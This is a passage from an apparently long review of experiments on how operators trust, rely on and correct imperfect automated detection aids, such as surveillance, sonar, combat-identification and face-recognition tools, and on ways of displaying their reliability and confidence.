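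How people judged the detector was also related to how well they caught its errors. Matzen and colleagues used no trust questionnaire, but they asked participants to estimate how often the detector had been right. Among those with the 50% detector, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85% for people who estimated it correctly. Those who overestimated it checked the letter inside a box as well as anyone but searched the rest of the image less thoroughly. The groups were small, and the experiment can't show whether the overestimate caused the less thorough searching or the reverse.

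The tank experiment found no single minimum reliability. Systems that only missed tanks never made people perform worse than they did alone, even when 27 of 36 tanks had no icon. Systems that produced false alarms made people miss more tanks than they did alone as soon as reliability fell a little below 100%. The harm was greater for distant tanks, where people couldn't easily check an icon. Monfort and colleagues conclude that designers should not rely on a fixed figure. A related dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, found that the minimum also depends on the task, because finding a vehicle and identifying its type make different demands. It reports "very little consistency" between the minimums for different measures of performance.

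A figure such as 70% is also difficult to apply because it can mean several things. The Sandia team measured the share of images the detector got right, including those where it correctly showed no box. By that measure, the tool in the earlier example of 10,000 clips is 90% reliable, although only 8% of its flags are right. A tool that never flagged anything would score 99%, because only one clip in 100 contains a target. A minimum taken from experiments in which 60% of images contained a target therefore can't be applied directly to footage in which targets are rare.

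Whether a tool is helpful also depends on what an agency wants from it. The false boxes in the fish photographs improved the counts but seem to have added about three seconds per image. That delay might be acceptable to a team that fears a wrong count but not to one that is short of staff. The most reliable way to find the minimum for a given job is to have operators do that job with and without the tool, on footage with a realistic number of targets, and compare their errors and time.

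### Letting users correct the boxes

Some tools let the operator delete a false box or draw a missing one, and developers may use these corrections to improve the detector. Operators might trust a tool more because they have some control over it, or less after spending hours repairing its mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), using a simulated face detector that was right on 80% of images.

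In their first experiment, 107 online workers reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. Some only said whether the detector's boxes were right, while others also fixed the wrong ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the detector was learning from their answers, although it never changed. At the end, participants rated their agreement with three statements about trust, including that the system performed reliably.

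According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust. But in this experiment, neither correcting boxes nor believing that the detector was learning had a significant effect on trust ratings. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who corrected boxes showed lower trust. The new experiment reused data from the earlier one for two of its four groups, so the two results are not independent.

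People who corrected the detector's boxes viewed its progress more negatively than those who only reported its mistakes. Their estimates of its accuracy also tended to be lower, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across all groups combined, estimates of accuracy dropped between the first and third rounds, although the detector was right equally often in each. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember an error better when they have to spend time correcting it.

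Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some participants could change the list of words on which the software had based its choice, but this had no detectable effect on trust. In these experiments, people thought the software was improving, although its accuracy also stayed the same.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of correction. A face is either in a box or not, so fixing a box means correcting a clear mistake, while choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like teaching. This explanation is plausible, but reading textbooks differs from looking at photographs in many other ways, and no experiment varied the kind of correction within a single task. Correcting boxes around vehicles would mostly be like correcting boxes around faces,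 though analysts could reasonably disagree about a blurred shape under trees.

The main reason for an operator to correct a detector is to improve it, but none of the detectors in these three experiments improved in response to corrections. In the team's earlier experiment, the detector improved for some participants and got worse for others, with no significant effect on the results. But sessions in the new face experiment averaged only about 11 minutes. An analyst might react differently if, after a month of corrections, the detector stopped marking the same shed as a truck.

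Control over a tool may also affect people's use of it more than their rating of it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output even slightly. Correcting a detector's boxes could therefore make an operator more critical of it but also more likely to keep it switched on.

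## Experiments on telling operators how reliable the tool is

An agency that cannot improve a tool can still tell operators how often it is wrong. In signal detection theory, the ideal operator needs this information to decide how much evidence to require when the tool flags something and when it doesn't. Real operators may use the information this way, or it may only change how much they like the tool.

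### False alarm rates in a search for mines

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people at a Canadian university to look for naval mines in sonar images of the seafloor. Half of the images contained a digitally inserted mine. In two blocks of 100 images, simulated target-recognition software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. In two blocks of 50, participants worked without the software. They received no feedback on their answers after the training.

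The software was right on 83% of the images in both aided blocks, but the balance of its errors differed.

| | Lower false alarm rate | Higher false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses, in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Flags that were correct | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| Unflagged images with no mine | 44 of 55 (80%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

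Every participant worked with both settings. The researchers told everyone that the software made mistakes and that its false alarm rate could change. Before each aided block, they also told half of the participants whether the rate was high (24%) or low (12%). The script described these figures as shares of all trials, but they were shares of the images without mines. Across all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. As printed, the script also pairs the high setting with fewer detected mines, although that setting found more.

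The informed group trusted the software more, but the difference was small and only just statistically significant. Doubling the false alarm rate had no detectable effect on trust in either group. Knocton and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced the trust of uninformed users, but their results do not show this.

The researchers measured reliance using response bias, a person's overall readiness to report a mine. Higher values mean more reluctance. In the uninformed group, the value fell from 1.12 with the lower false alarm rate to 1.01 with the higher one, so people reported mines more readily when the software gave more false alarms. The informed group's change, from 1.12 to 1.09, was not significant. Knocton and colleagues see the uninformed group's shift as a possible sign of over-reliance, because mines were equally common in both blocks.

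The informed group's smaller change in bias is harder to interpret. Under signal detection theory, someone who is 84% accurate alone and whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's should lower their bias by only about 0.05 between the two settings, if misses and false reports are equally bad. The informed group's change of 0.03 is slightly closer to this than the uninformed group's 0.11, but someone who ignored the rectangles altogether would show no change. The paper does not report how often participants accepted flags or found mines that the software had missed, so it is unclear whether the informed group used the software better or just used it less.

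Knowing the false alarm rate did not significantly improve performance. Participants were right on 84% of images in their second unaided block, 81% with the lower false alarm rate and 82% with the higher one. With the higher rate, they were significantly worse at telling images with mines from images without them than in that unaided block, and significantly less confident. Under the assumptions above, an ideal operator using this software would have been right about 90% of the time. The tool was about as good at the task as the participants in both groups, but neither group did better with its help.

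One possible reason is that operators need to know the tool's precision to judge how far to believe a flag, and a false alarm rate does not directly give them that. In *Not All Information Is Equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2020) had 60 people do a simulated surveillance task with an imperfect threat detector and gave them different figures for its reliability. People who were told how often it was correct when it raised a flag and when it did not, or how often it was right overall, relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than people who were told what share of threats it detected and what share of safe cases it correctly passed.

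### Combat identification and camouflaged soldiers

Earlier experiments on combat identification give better evidence that telling operators how reliable an aid is can improve how they rely on it. The aid in these experiments is a rifle-mounted device, not a vision tool. It sends a signal to a target, and a friendly soldier's transponder answers. If no answer comes, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

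Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people decide whether to shoot at simulated targets with help from an automated identification aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants what it was. The informed participants adjusted their response bias more appropriately to the aid's reliability, so their reliance on the aid was better matched to how reliable it was. Participants' reliance correlated with their trust in the aid but not with their beliefs about its reliability.

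One possible reason for the difference from the sonar result is that Wang and colleagues varied how often the aid was right, which gave informed participants a good reason to rely on it more at some times than at others. The sonar software was right equally often at both settings, so an ideal operator would hardly have changed their overall readiness to report a mine.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) continued this work in *Beyond Identity* by putting the reliability information on the aid's display. They found that some formats led to more appropriate reliance than others. A display has an advantage over a briefing because software can update the reliability figure during a mission.

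Explaining why a tool makes mistakes, without saying how often, can have a different effect. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, including when the aid was not reliable enough to justify them. This is understandable, because knowing that software can mistake a shadow for a person makes its mistakes seem more reasonable but doesn't tell anyone how common they are.

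### Learning reliability from experience

Operators who receive no reliability figures have to judge a tool by watching it work. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, closely followed this process in 12 people who supervised simulated software that reported whether satellite data showed troop movements. Two reports appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could open a report, check it against a visual image, a thermal image and some technical data, and then agree or disagree. They also chose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, a task that competed for their attention.

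Each participant completed four sessions on different days. The software was right 67% of the time in two sessions and 84% in the other two. The researchers told participants that each session used a different system, but not how reliable each system was. They also varied whether the software described its confidence in terse or natural language, and sometimes had it state a confidence that didn't match its actual reliability.

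Every 45 seconds, the task paused and participants moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system, giving 2,304 ratings in total. Meanwhile, sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, sweating, eye movements and two kinds of brain activity. The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from these signals, background surveys and records of what participants clicked. On six-minute trials left out of the training data, the model's typical error was 13% of the length of the scale. The training data included other trials by the same people, though, and predictions were worse for people who were not in it at all.

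The ratings show that trust can change within a minute or two. Some participants gave steady ratings throughout, while others moved repeatedly from one end of the scale to the other. A questionnaire at the end of a session would miss these swings. But Rindfuss and colleagues do not report whether people trusted the 84% system more than the 67% one, or relied on it more, so their predictions of trust do not show whether that trust was deserved.

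Simple arithmetic suggests that operators would be slow to learn these rates from experience. In a six-minute trial of 24 reports, the 67% system would by chance make five or fewer errors about one time in seven, and the 84% system would make six or more about one time in six. Even someone who always knew the right answer could confuse the two systems after a single trial. They would be much easier to tell apart over a session of 144 reports, where the expected numbers of errors are about 48 and 23.

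The participants could find an error only by opening a report and noticing a conflict in the data, and the researchers had told them that the software had information they could not see. Analysts who rarely get feedback are in a similar position, so telling them the tool's measured reliability could spare them a long period of guesswork.

### An aid that people know is 95% accurate

Telling people clearly how reliable a tool is does not guarantee that they will use it well. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 online participants in the United States whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 after seeing the answer of a simulated face-recognition system. The researchers told them several times that the system was right on 95% of pairs, and excluded anyone who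 could not recall this afterwards.

Participants judged 82.2% of pairs correctly alone and 91.3% with the system. They would have scored 95% by always copying its answers. Because all participants knew the system's accuracy, the experiment can't measure the effect of disclosing it, but it can test whether distrust explains why they scored below 95%.

Before using the system, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. The typical improvement was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who did not. Both groups still fell short of 95%. Participants who trusted the system more relative to their confidence in themselves tended to improve more, but the correlation was only 0.32. Distrust therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though people who trust a system may also differ in other ways.

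Trust also made people less likely to catch the system's mistakes. Participants who trusted the system corrected 53% of its wrong answers, compared with 67% for those who did not. Without the system's answer, both groups were right on about 78% of these difficult pairs. The percentages are rough because each participant saw only two wrong answers.

The average participant made about 3.5 mistakes in 40 aided pairs. Based on these figures, an estimated 0.9 of those mistakes came from accepting one of the system's two errors, and the other 2.6 from overruling it when it was right. More trust would reduce mistaken overrulings but increase the number of system errors that people accept. Someone who always accepted the system's answer would score 95%, the same as the system alone, so doing better requires skill at picking which answers to overrule. Fifteen participants got a perfect score with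 the system, and 22 others made one mistake. Participants who scored 95% or more with the system had also been better than the rest at judging faces without it, at 86% against 79%.

Overconfidence does not explain why people overruled a system they knew was usually right. After judging pairs of faces unaided, participants estimated their own accuracy at 64% on average, well below the true figure. They estimated the system's accuracy at 88%, yet expected to score only 81.5% with its help. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have expected to reject some of its correct answers. People may have overruled the system because its overall accuracy had little influence on them when they were looking at two faces that seemed different.

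Examples may do more than a percentage to improve people's opinion of a tool. Before the aided pairs, the researchers showed participants two of the system's correct answers and one of its wrong answers. Afterwards, 79% said they would rather repeat the task with the system than with another person, compared with 50% in an earlier experiment without such examples. The researchers suggest that seeing the system solve difficult pairs may have impressed people, but they collected the data for the two experiments in 2021 and 2023, and attitudes to AI may have changed in between.

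### Tired operators

Students and online workers do a short task while alert. By contrast, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 active-duty military personnel, trained to find threats on the seafloor, over about 24 hours without sleep. They searched sonar images in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 the next morning. Everyone worked without the tool in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three.

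The tool drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. Participants knew which type of object the tool was meant to detect but not the tool's error rates, which the researchers also left out of the published paper for security reasons. The tool behaved the same way in every session.

When participants were alert, they found 79% of targets with or without the tool. The table shows their results in the aided sessions as they grew tired.

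| | Alert | Half past midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct marks rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| False marks accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Trust in the tool, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Confidence in their own false reports, from 1 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Participants' trust in the tool fell, but their use of its marks did not detectably change. They became more confident in their false reports, while their confidence in correct ones stayed about the same, so their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real searches, commanders use such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat.

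Fatigue may not be the only cause. The sessions in which participants were tired always came last, so by then they had also spent longer with an imperfect tool. Smith and colleagues think fatigue is the more likely cause because participants' ratings of their familiarity with the tool did not change, but someone can lose patience with a tool's mistakes without feeling more familiar with it. The experiment also cannot show that the tool protected people from the effects of fatigue, because nobody worked without it when tired. The researchers think experience with the task probably explains the steady performance.

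They suggest, but did not test, that telling operators how reliable the tool is, or how confident it is in each mark, might help. A reliability figure might reduce the number of false marks that people accept, but it would not directly correct a tired operator's confidence in their own judgement.

### Whether a stated rate still holds

The practical objection to disclosure is that a rate describes only the conditions of the test that produced it. The best face recognition systems, for example, exceed 99.9% accuracy in some standard tests, but Carragher and colleagues point out that many of these tests create non-matching pairs by comparing every face with every other. Most such pairs look nothing alike. Tests for people use pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart, so the same system could score very differently on the two kinds of test.

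A reliability figure can also mislead when the tool's error rates don't change. Half of the images in the sonar experiment contained a mine, but Smith and colleagues note that military operators may search a whole dataset without finding a threat. The table applies the error rates of Knocton and colleagues' software to images in which mines are rarer.

| Images that contain a mine | Precision at the lower false alarm rate | Precision at the higher false alarm rate |
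|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 79% |
| 10% | 42% | 29% |
| 1% | 6% | 4% |

Telling an operator that "79% of flags are correct" would be badly misleading where one image in 100 holds a mine. A false alarm rate of 24% would still be accurate there, but few people could work out from it that 96% of the flags were wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is easier to use than the false alarm rate, but unlike that rate it depends on how common targets are. An agency that knows roughly how common targets are in an area can calculate the expected precision and give it to its operators.

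Changes in weather, terrain or sensor are harder to handle because they can alter the error rates. A reliability figure measured in clear daylight may encourage an analyst to accept night detections that deserve a second look. Giving no figure might then be safer than giving an outdated one, at least for operators who would otherwise check carefully.

Separate reliability rates for separate conditions would be more useful to operators than one overall rate. Suppose a tool's boxes are right 80% of the time over open ground by day and 40% of the time over a town at night. An overall figure of 60% would be wrong in both conditions, but with a figure for each, the analyst would know when to be more careful. The combat identification experiments give some reason to expect that operators would adjust, since people relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was at the time.

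Separate rates for each set of conditions require much more testing. An agency would have to check roughly 250 detections to estimate a precision of about 80% to within five points either way. Covering three kinds of terrain, by day and by night, would take about 1,500 detections for one kind of object and one sensor. Measuring misses takes still more work, because someone has to search the footage for objects the tool did not mark. The agency would have to repeat the tests after each software update. Some combinations will remain untested, and the display should show their rates as unknown so that operators do not assume a figure from easier conditions applies.

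## Experiments on showing confidence for each detection

A reliability figure for night-time detections over towns is the same for every detection, although some are much more likely to be right than others. Showing each detection's confidence score could help an analyst tell them apart. Most detectors already produce the score, so displaying it takes little extra work, but few experiments have tested what people do with it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from 2026, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate certainty. The experiments closest to surveillance used satellite photographs, simulated combat and laboratory search tasks. Others come from medicine, road traffic and salary prediction.

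### Forms of display

Suppose a detector gives a dark shape under some trees a score of 0.7 for "vehicle". The table compares seven ways to show this.

| Form | What appears | What the viewer has to work out | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Vehicle 0.70" | What the number measures, and whether 0.70 is high for this tool | Whether the doubt comes from the image or from gaps in the training data |
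| Word | "Possible vehicle" | How likely "possible" is | Differences between scores that share a word |
| Bar | A bar filled to 70% | What the full and empty ends stand for | Small differences, especially at a glance |
| Row of dots | Seven of ten dots filled | What the dots count | Differences lost in rounding, such as 0.66 and 0.74 |
| Box opacity | A slightly faded outline | How faded the box is, against a changing background | Doubtful objects, because faint boxes are easy to overlook |
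| Heat map | Colour that deepens where a vehicle is more likely | How depth of colour relates to probability | Where one object ends and the next begins |
| Animation | A bar or dots whose level keeps changing | The average level and the size of the swings | The uncertainty, at any single moment |

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites a study by MacEachren and colleagues in which people rated how intuitively six visual features convey uncertainty. Fuzziness rated highest and transparency lowest. Fading the box around a doubtful detection is therefore a weak way to show uncertainty, and it also makes the object harder to notice just when the analyst should look more closely. The paper also cites evidence that people understand counts, such as 7 out of 10, better than percentages, especially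 if they are uncomfortable with numbers.

People can misread even a plain percentage if nobody explains it. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people crossed a virtual street in front of a driverless car. A screen on the car showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20% underneath. Four participants thought the figure was the car's battery level.

Wording can affect how hard people search. *The message matters*, a study of cancer detection in mammograms, cites earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly after researchers told them the software was less accurate. A label such as "possible vehicle" might have a similar effect on analysts, but the word "possible" would soon mean little to them if most labels on the screen began with it.

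### Shading instead of boxes

The best evidence for a graded display in overhead imagery comes from Kneusel and Mozer's *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016). They asked online participants to find McDonald's restaurants in black-and-white satellite photographs of American towns. A neural network had estimated the probability that each small patch of a photograph contained one.

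Kneusel and Mozer showed these estimates in two ways. Soft highlighting tinted the photograph red, more strongly where a restaurant was more likely, but kept each pixel's brightness so that the detail stayed visible. Hard highlighting drew red boxes where the probability of a restaurant was above 0.5. It drew an average of six boxes per photograph, and at least five in six were wrong because no photograph contained more than one restaurant.

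The table gives results from three experiments, with 84 participants in the first and 90 in each of the others.

| | No marks | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks before finding the restaurant | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Restaurants found, with unlimited clicks | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, with one answer per photograph | 18% | 29% | 34% |

Shading also saved time in the first experiment, where people who worked with both kinds of display took 5.2 seconds to find a restaurant with shading and 7.4 seconds with boxes. But in the second experiment, shading slowed people down on photographs without a restaurant, which took 11.3 seconds with shading and 9.6 with boxes. An analyst whose footage is almost all empty would therefore lose time with shading far more often than they would save it.

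The third experiment is the most realistic because participants could not keep clicking until they were right. Both displays led people to find more restaurants but also to report more that were not there. Sensitivity (d′) averaged 2.07 without marks, 2.45 with boxes and 2.60 with shading. Either display was clearly better than none, but the advantage of shading over boxes fell just short of statistical significance. When Kneusel and Mozer pooled everyone's answers, people with either display did better than both the network alone and people alone. In many other experiments with automated aids, people with help do worse than the aid itself. The network examined patches separately, while people could also use context, such as the tendency of restaurants to be on main roads.

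Shading gave people more information than boxes did. A restaurant with a probability of 0.4 was tinted pink in the shaded display but unmarked in the display with boxes, and people were better at finding such restaurants with shading. Lowering the threshold for boxes might have achieved some of the same improvement, but with more clutter.

An earlier experiment in the series suggests that gradation itself helps. Forty-one people looked for the digit 2 in a grid of a hundred handwritten digits, each shaded according to a simulated classifier's probability that it was a 2. In one condition, the shade darkened gradually as the probability rose. In the other, digits were dark if the probability was above 0.5 and light if it was below. The two displays looked much alike, but people found the 2s faster with the graded one. The effect was small to medium, and it appeared even though all the simulated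 classifiers were weak.

None of these experiments measured trust, and all used still pictures. In video, the tint would shift with every small change in the network's estimates, so a heat map could shimmer across the whole screen. The participants were novices at reading satellite images. Kneusel and Mozer note that experts typically reject boxes for marking images, and leave open how much experts would benefit from either display.

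### On the image or beside it

A designer can also leave the image unmarked and put the information in a panel beside it. Researchers at Sandia compared the two positions in an early version of their search task, in which people looked for a perfect letter T (Gastelum, 2020). Three displays marked the suspected letter on the image with a box, a heat map or a coloured mask. Two others put a histogram or a line of text, such as "The target is in the top left quadrant", beside the image.

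Participants were generally faster and more accurate with marks on the image. Averaged over the five displays, a correct indication raised the share of Ts they found from 74% to over 90% and cut the time from 4.3 seconds to less than 2.9. Someone reading a panel has to look away from the image, remember what they read and find the place it refers to. An analyst watching several moving vehicles would also have to match each number in a side panel to its box.

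Marks on the image reduce accuracy when they are in the wrong place. When the simulated detector missed the T and marked another letter, participants were right on about 68% of images. Their unaided score was 71% according to Gastelum's presentation and 74% according to a later one by Gastelum and colleagues, so the loss was between three and six percentage points. Kneusel and Mozer cite a more serious case from mammography, in which marking the wrong place led to twice as many missed cancers as marking nothing.

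A mark that varies with confidence might draw less attention to a doubtful detection. Gardony and colleagues cite evidence that showing how uncertain software is reduces attentional tunnelling, the tendency to look at the marked place and neglect the rest. The Sandia comparison does not test this, because none of its five displays showed confidence. Showing a score only when the user asks for it is another way to limit clutter. Kneusel and Mozer cite research on medical scans in which software that did this helped readers judge suspicious areas better than ordinary marks did.

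Results from online novices may exaggerate how easily a wrong mark would mislead an analyst. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes a test in which people looked for cooling towers in photographs with simulated software that was right 80% of the time. Both novices and specialists in the nuclear fuel cycle benefited when the software was right. When it was wrong, novices made more mistakes than they did without it, but specialists did not. However, few specialists took part, and the researchers expect that experts facing unfamiliar equipment would behave more like novices.

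### An animated threat estimate

Gardony and colleagues tested animated displays on 36 active-duty American soldiers, who wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a simulated soldier walk briskly towards them along a city street. They had to decide from the figure's camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The researchers blended a friendly and an enemy pattern in different proportions, so some figures were clear cases and others were almost evenly mixed. The figure started either 50 or 75 metres away. Participants also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian, and a running score encouraged them to be quick.

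Each soldier completed three blocks. In one, the figure had only a plain box around it. In the other two, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed a simulated threat estimate, from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy). The scale is easy to misread because an empty row of dots means the figure is rated certainly friendly, while five filled dots mean the rating is completely uncertain.

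The estimate changed ten times a second. Gardony and colleagues based this display on hypothetical outcome plots, which convey uncertainty by showing a rapid series of possible answers. Successive readings might be 40, 80, 55 and 90 when uncertainty is high, and 84, 88, 86 and 87 when it is low. The viewer judges the most likely answer from the average of the readings and the uncertainty from how much they vary. In this experiment, the estimate became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached.

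After excluding people for reasons such as discomfort and drowsiness, the researchers analysed data from 29 soldiers. The animated estimates had little or no effect on how often soldiers were wrong overall. The clarity of the camouflage and the starting distance had much larger effects. Soldiers misjudged 40% of figures that started far away and 30% of those that started nearer.

Differences appeared when Gardony and colleagues looked only at figures with unmixed camouflage and separated "enemy" responses from "friendly" ones.

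| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" responses that were wrong | "Friendly" responses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

With the plain box, soldiers were wrong less often when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friendly". The researchers interpret this as caution learned in training, since a wrong "enemy" response could mean shooting a comrade. The pattern held with all three displays for near figures, but disappeared with the bar and the dots for far ones.

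These percentages are uncertain. The printed range for the 39% of wrong "enemy" responses with the bar is 1% to 22%, which cannot be right because it excludes 39%, so the differences between the two kinds of response are more reliable. For far figures, the estimated difference was 19 points with the plain box, zero with the bar and about 4 points with the dots. Even the 19-point difference is uncertain, because its range just includes zero.

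Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the figure was hard to see, but they did not ask the soldiers how much they trusted it. Another possible explanation is that the movement above the box distracted soldiers from the camouflage. A coding error delayed the far figures by about a second, which made response times hard to interpret, so the researchers left those times out of the analysis. The paper does not report whether each response agreed with the reading displayed at that moment, which would be one way to test for reliance.

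If the soldiers relied on the estimate, it does not seem to have helped them. The share of "enemy" responses that were wrong rose from 18% with the box to 33% with the dots, while the share for "friendly" responses hardly changed. The ranges for 18% and 33% overlap, so the increase may be partly chance. But the estimate was least accurate while the figure was far away, so soldiers who followed it then would have adopted its early mistakes.

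### Telling animation from flicker

An operator could easily mistake a reading that jumps ten times a second for a fault. In Gardony and colleagues' design, the box stayed on the figure and only the bar or dots moved, which offers one way to distinguish a changing reading from a fault. Operators could interpret movement in the indicator as doubt about what the object is, and a vanishing box as a sign that the detector had lost it. The paper does not report whether the soldiers understood the movement this way. They took 3.3 seconds on average to respond, long enough for about 33 readings, but they were also looking at camouflage and windows.

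Putting the animation in a separate indicator does not fully solve the problem, because a bar connected directly to a detector's raw score would also jump about, for the same reasons that boxes flicker. It could look just like a bar animated to show a carefully estimated range of possibilities. With recorded video, an operator could tell the two apart by pausing, since the raw-score bar would stop with the picture while a deliberate animation could keep running through the possible values. An operator watching live video could not use this test.

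Luo and colleagues' street-crossing experiment shows how people may interpret unexplained hesitation. In half of the trials, the car showed its confidence through movement instead of a percentage. It braked, sped up a little and braked again, with sharper changes when its confidence was low. Seven participants understood this as uncertainty or hesitation. Three thought the system had made an error, three thought the car had changed its mind, and two were confused. Participants also found the movement less intuitive when confidence was low.

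Those participants had received no explanation, and trained operators would probably do better. Still, the result is a reason not to make a box itself blink or shake to express doubt. A safer design would keep the box steady, animate only an indicator at a fixed rhythm, and let the operator replace that indicator with a still range such as "40 to 90". Researchers could test this design by asking operators to tell real flicker from deliberate animation. Gardony and colleagues cite evidence that people estimate a spread of possible outcomes better from animations than from error bars, but reading a chart is calmer than watching a drone feed.

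### Whether people use the score well

People change their behaviour when they see a confidence score. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, users trusted the software less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when it displayed low confidence. High confidence raised trust slightly. *AISIM*, which tested a medical imaging assistant, found that the odds of a user's answer matching the software's suggestion were 2.9 times as high when the displayed confidence was high as when it was low. For example, if half of the answers matched at low confidence, about 75% would match at high confidence.

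If people agree more often with high-confidence suggestions, that does not prove that displaying the scores improves decisions. Images that are easy for software are often easy for people too, so some of the extra agreement would occur even if the scores were hidden. To measure the effect of the display, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same suggestions without the scores.

*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) included such a group, though its task involved no images. The study gave 112 online participants eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants answered and said how sure they were, then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. They also rated how much they had relied on the model. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw the model's confidence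 in it. A third also saw how often the model was right about each income group, and a fourth also got explanations of the prediction.

Across all four groups, people's reliance ratings were 7.8% lower when they were confident in their own answer and 2.4% higher when the model was confident. The 2.4% average includes the group who never saw the model's confidence, so these two figures alone don't show that self-confidence matters more than three times as much as the model's confidence. In the group that saw only the prediction and its confidence, ratings were 9.8% higher when the model was confident. In the two groups with more information, the model's confidence made almost no difference.

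A displayed score can therefore influence people about as much as their own confidence does, but it may have little effect when they also see other information. If an agency shows each detection's score alongside the tool's overall error rates, analysts might pay attention to the error rates and stop looking at the scores. The evidence covers only how much people said they relied on the model, which may differ from how much it changed their answers.

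The results for accuracy are less clear. The model was right on 75% of the cases, about as often as participants were on their own. With the model's help, all three groups that saw its confidence did significantly better than 75%, and the group that saw only predictions did not. However, two of those three groups had already done better than the others before they saw any advice. The group that saw only predictions also improved significantly on cases where participants were unsure and the model was confident, even though they couldn't see its confidence. People who are unsure may accept good advice whether or not they see a confidence score.

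The cases that people see may affect their trust more than the way a display presents confidence. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (*In Automation We Trust*, 2020) asked people to help train a simulated image classifier by checking its labels on 25 images. Some people saw only images on which the classifier had high confidence, some saw only low-confidence images, and others saw a random mixture, a sequence from low to high confidence, or one from high to low. The researchers combined these five selections with seven displays, which ranged from no confidence information, through numbers and bar charts, to maps that placed the image among all the others.

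People who had trained the classifier on high-confidence images later changed fewer of its labels and trusted it more. The display also had some effect, which depended on the images selected, but Iuzzolino and colleagues conclude that the selection may have been the main influence. This is a practical problem because training software often selects the images with the lowest confidence for analysts to review, since corrections to those are the most useful. Analysts who see mostly those images could come to trust the tool too little. Showing them only easy images would raise their trust without making the classifier better.

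The US Air Force Research Laboratory took part in a study of how people use confidence from moment to moment. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues analysed written comments from 130 online participants who had checked a classifier's labels on pictures of cats and dogs. Participants had 15 seconds to check 15 pictures, about three of which were mislabelled, and lost 25 cents for each error that remained. The researchers call the display "confidence intervals", but participants saw only a green border around a picture if the classifier's confidence was at least 80% and a yellow border if it was lower.

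Half of the experiment used a classifier with fairly well-calibrated confidence, and the other half used one that was highly confident whether it was right or wrong. People with the calibrated classifier were more than four times as likely to comment that it was accurate when confident. They also more often mentioned trusting it and said that they had used the coloured borders. One participant had been losing money before deciding to "just focus on the images with the yellow border". With one second per picture, that is a sensible way to use the tool, as long as few of the pictures with green borders are misclassified.

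Everyone in this experiment saw coloured borders, so it shows the value of accurate confidence over misleading confidence, but not whether showing confidence helps at all. The paper reports the differences between the groups as percentages without giving the number of comments, and some may rest on only a few people. Meyers and colleagues cite related experiments in which people using the calibrated classifier performed better and decided faster, which makes the comments more convincing.

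### Honest or worrying

A low score can make people trust a tool more because it shows them the tool's limits, or less because the tool may be wrong. Luo and colleagues found both reactions when they interviewed the 26 pedestrians in their experiment. Twelve said they would trust a driverless car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one described this as a sign of "the system's honesty". Eight said they would trust it less, some because they felt such a car should not make mistakes. Four said they would trust it more only if its confidence was high.

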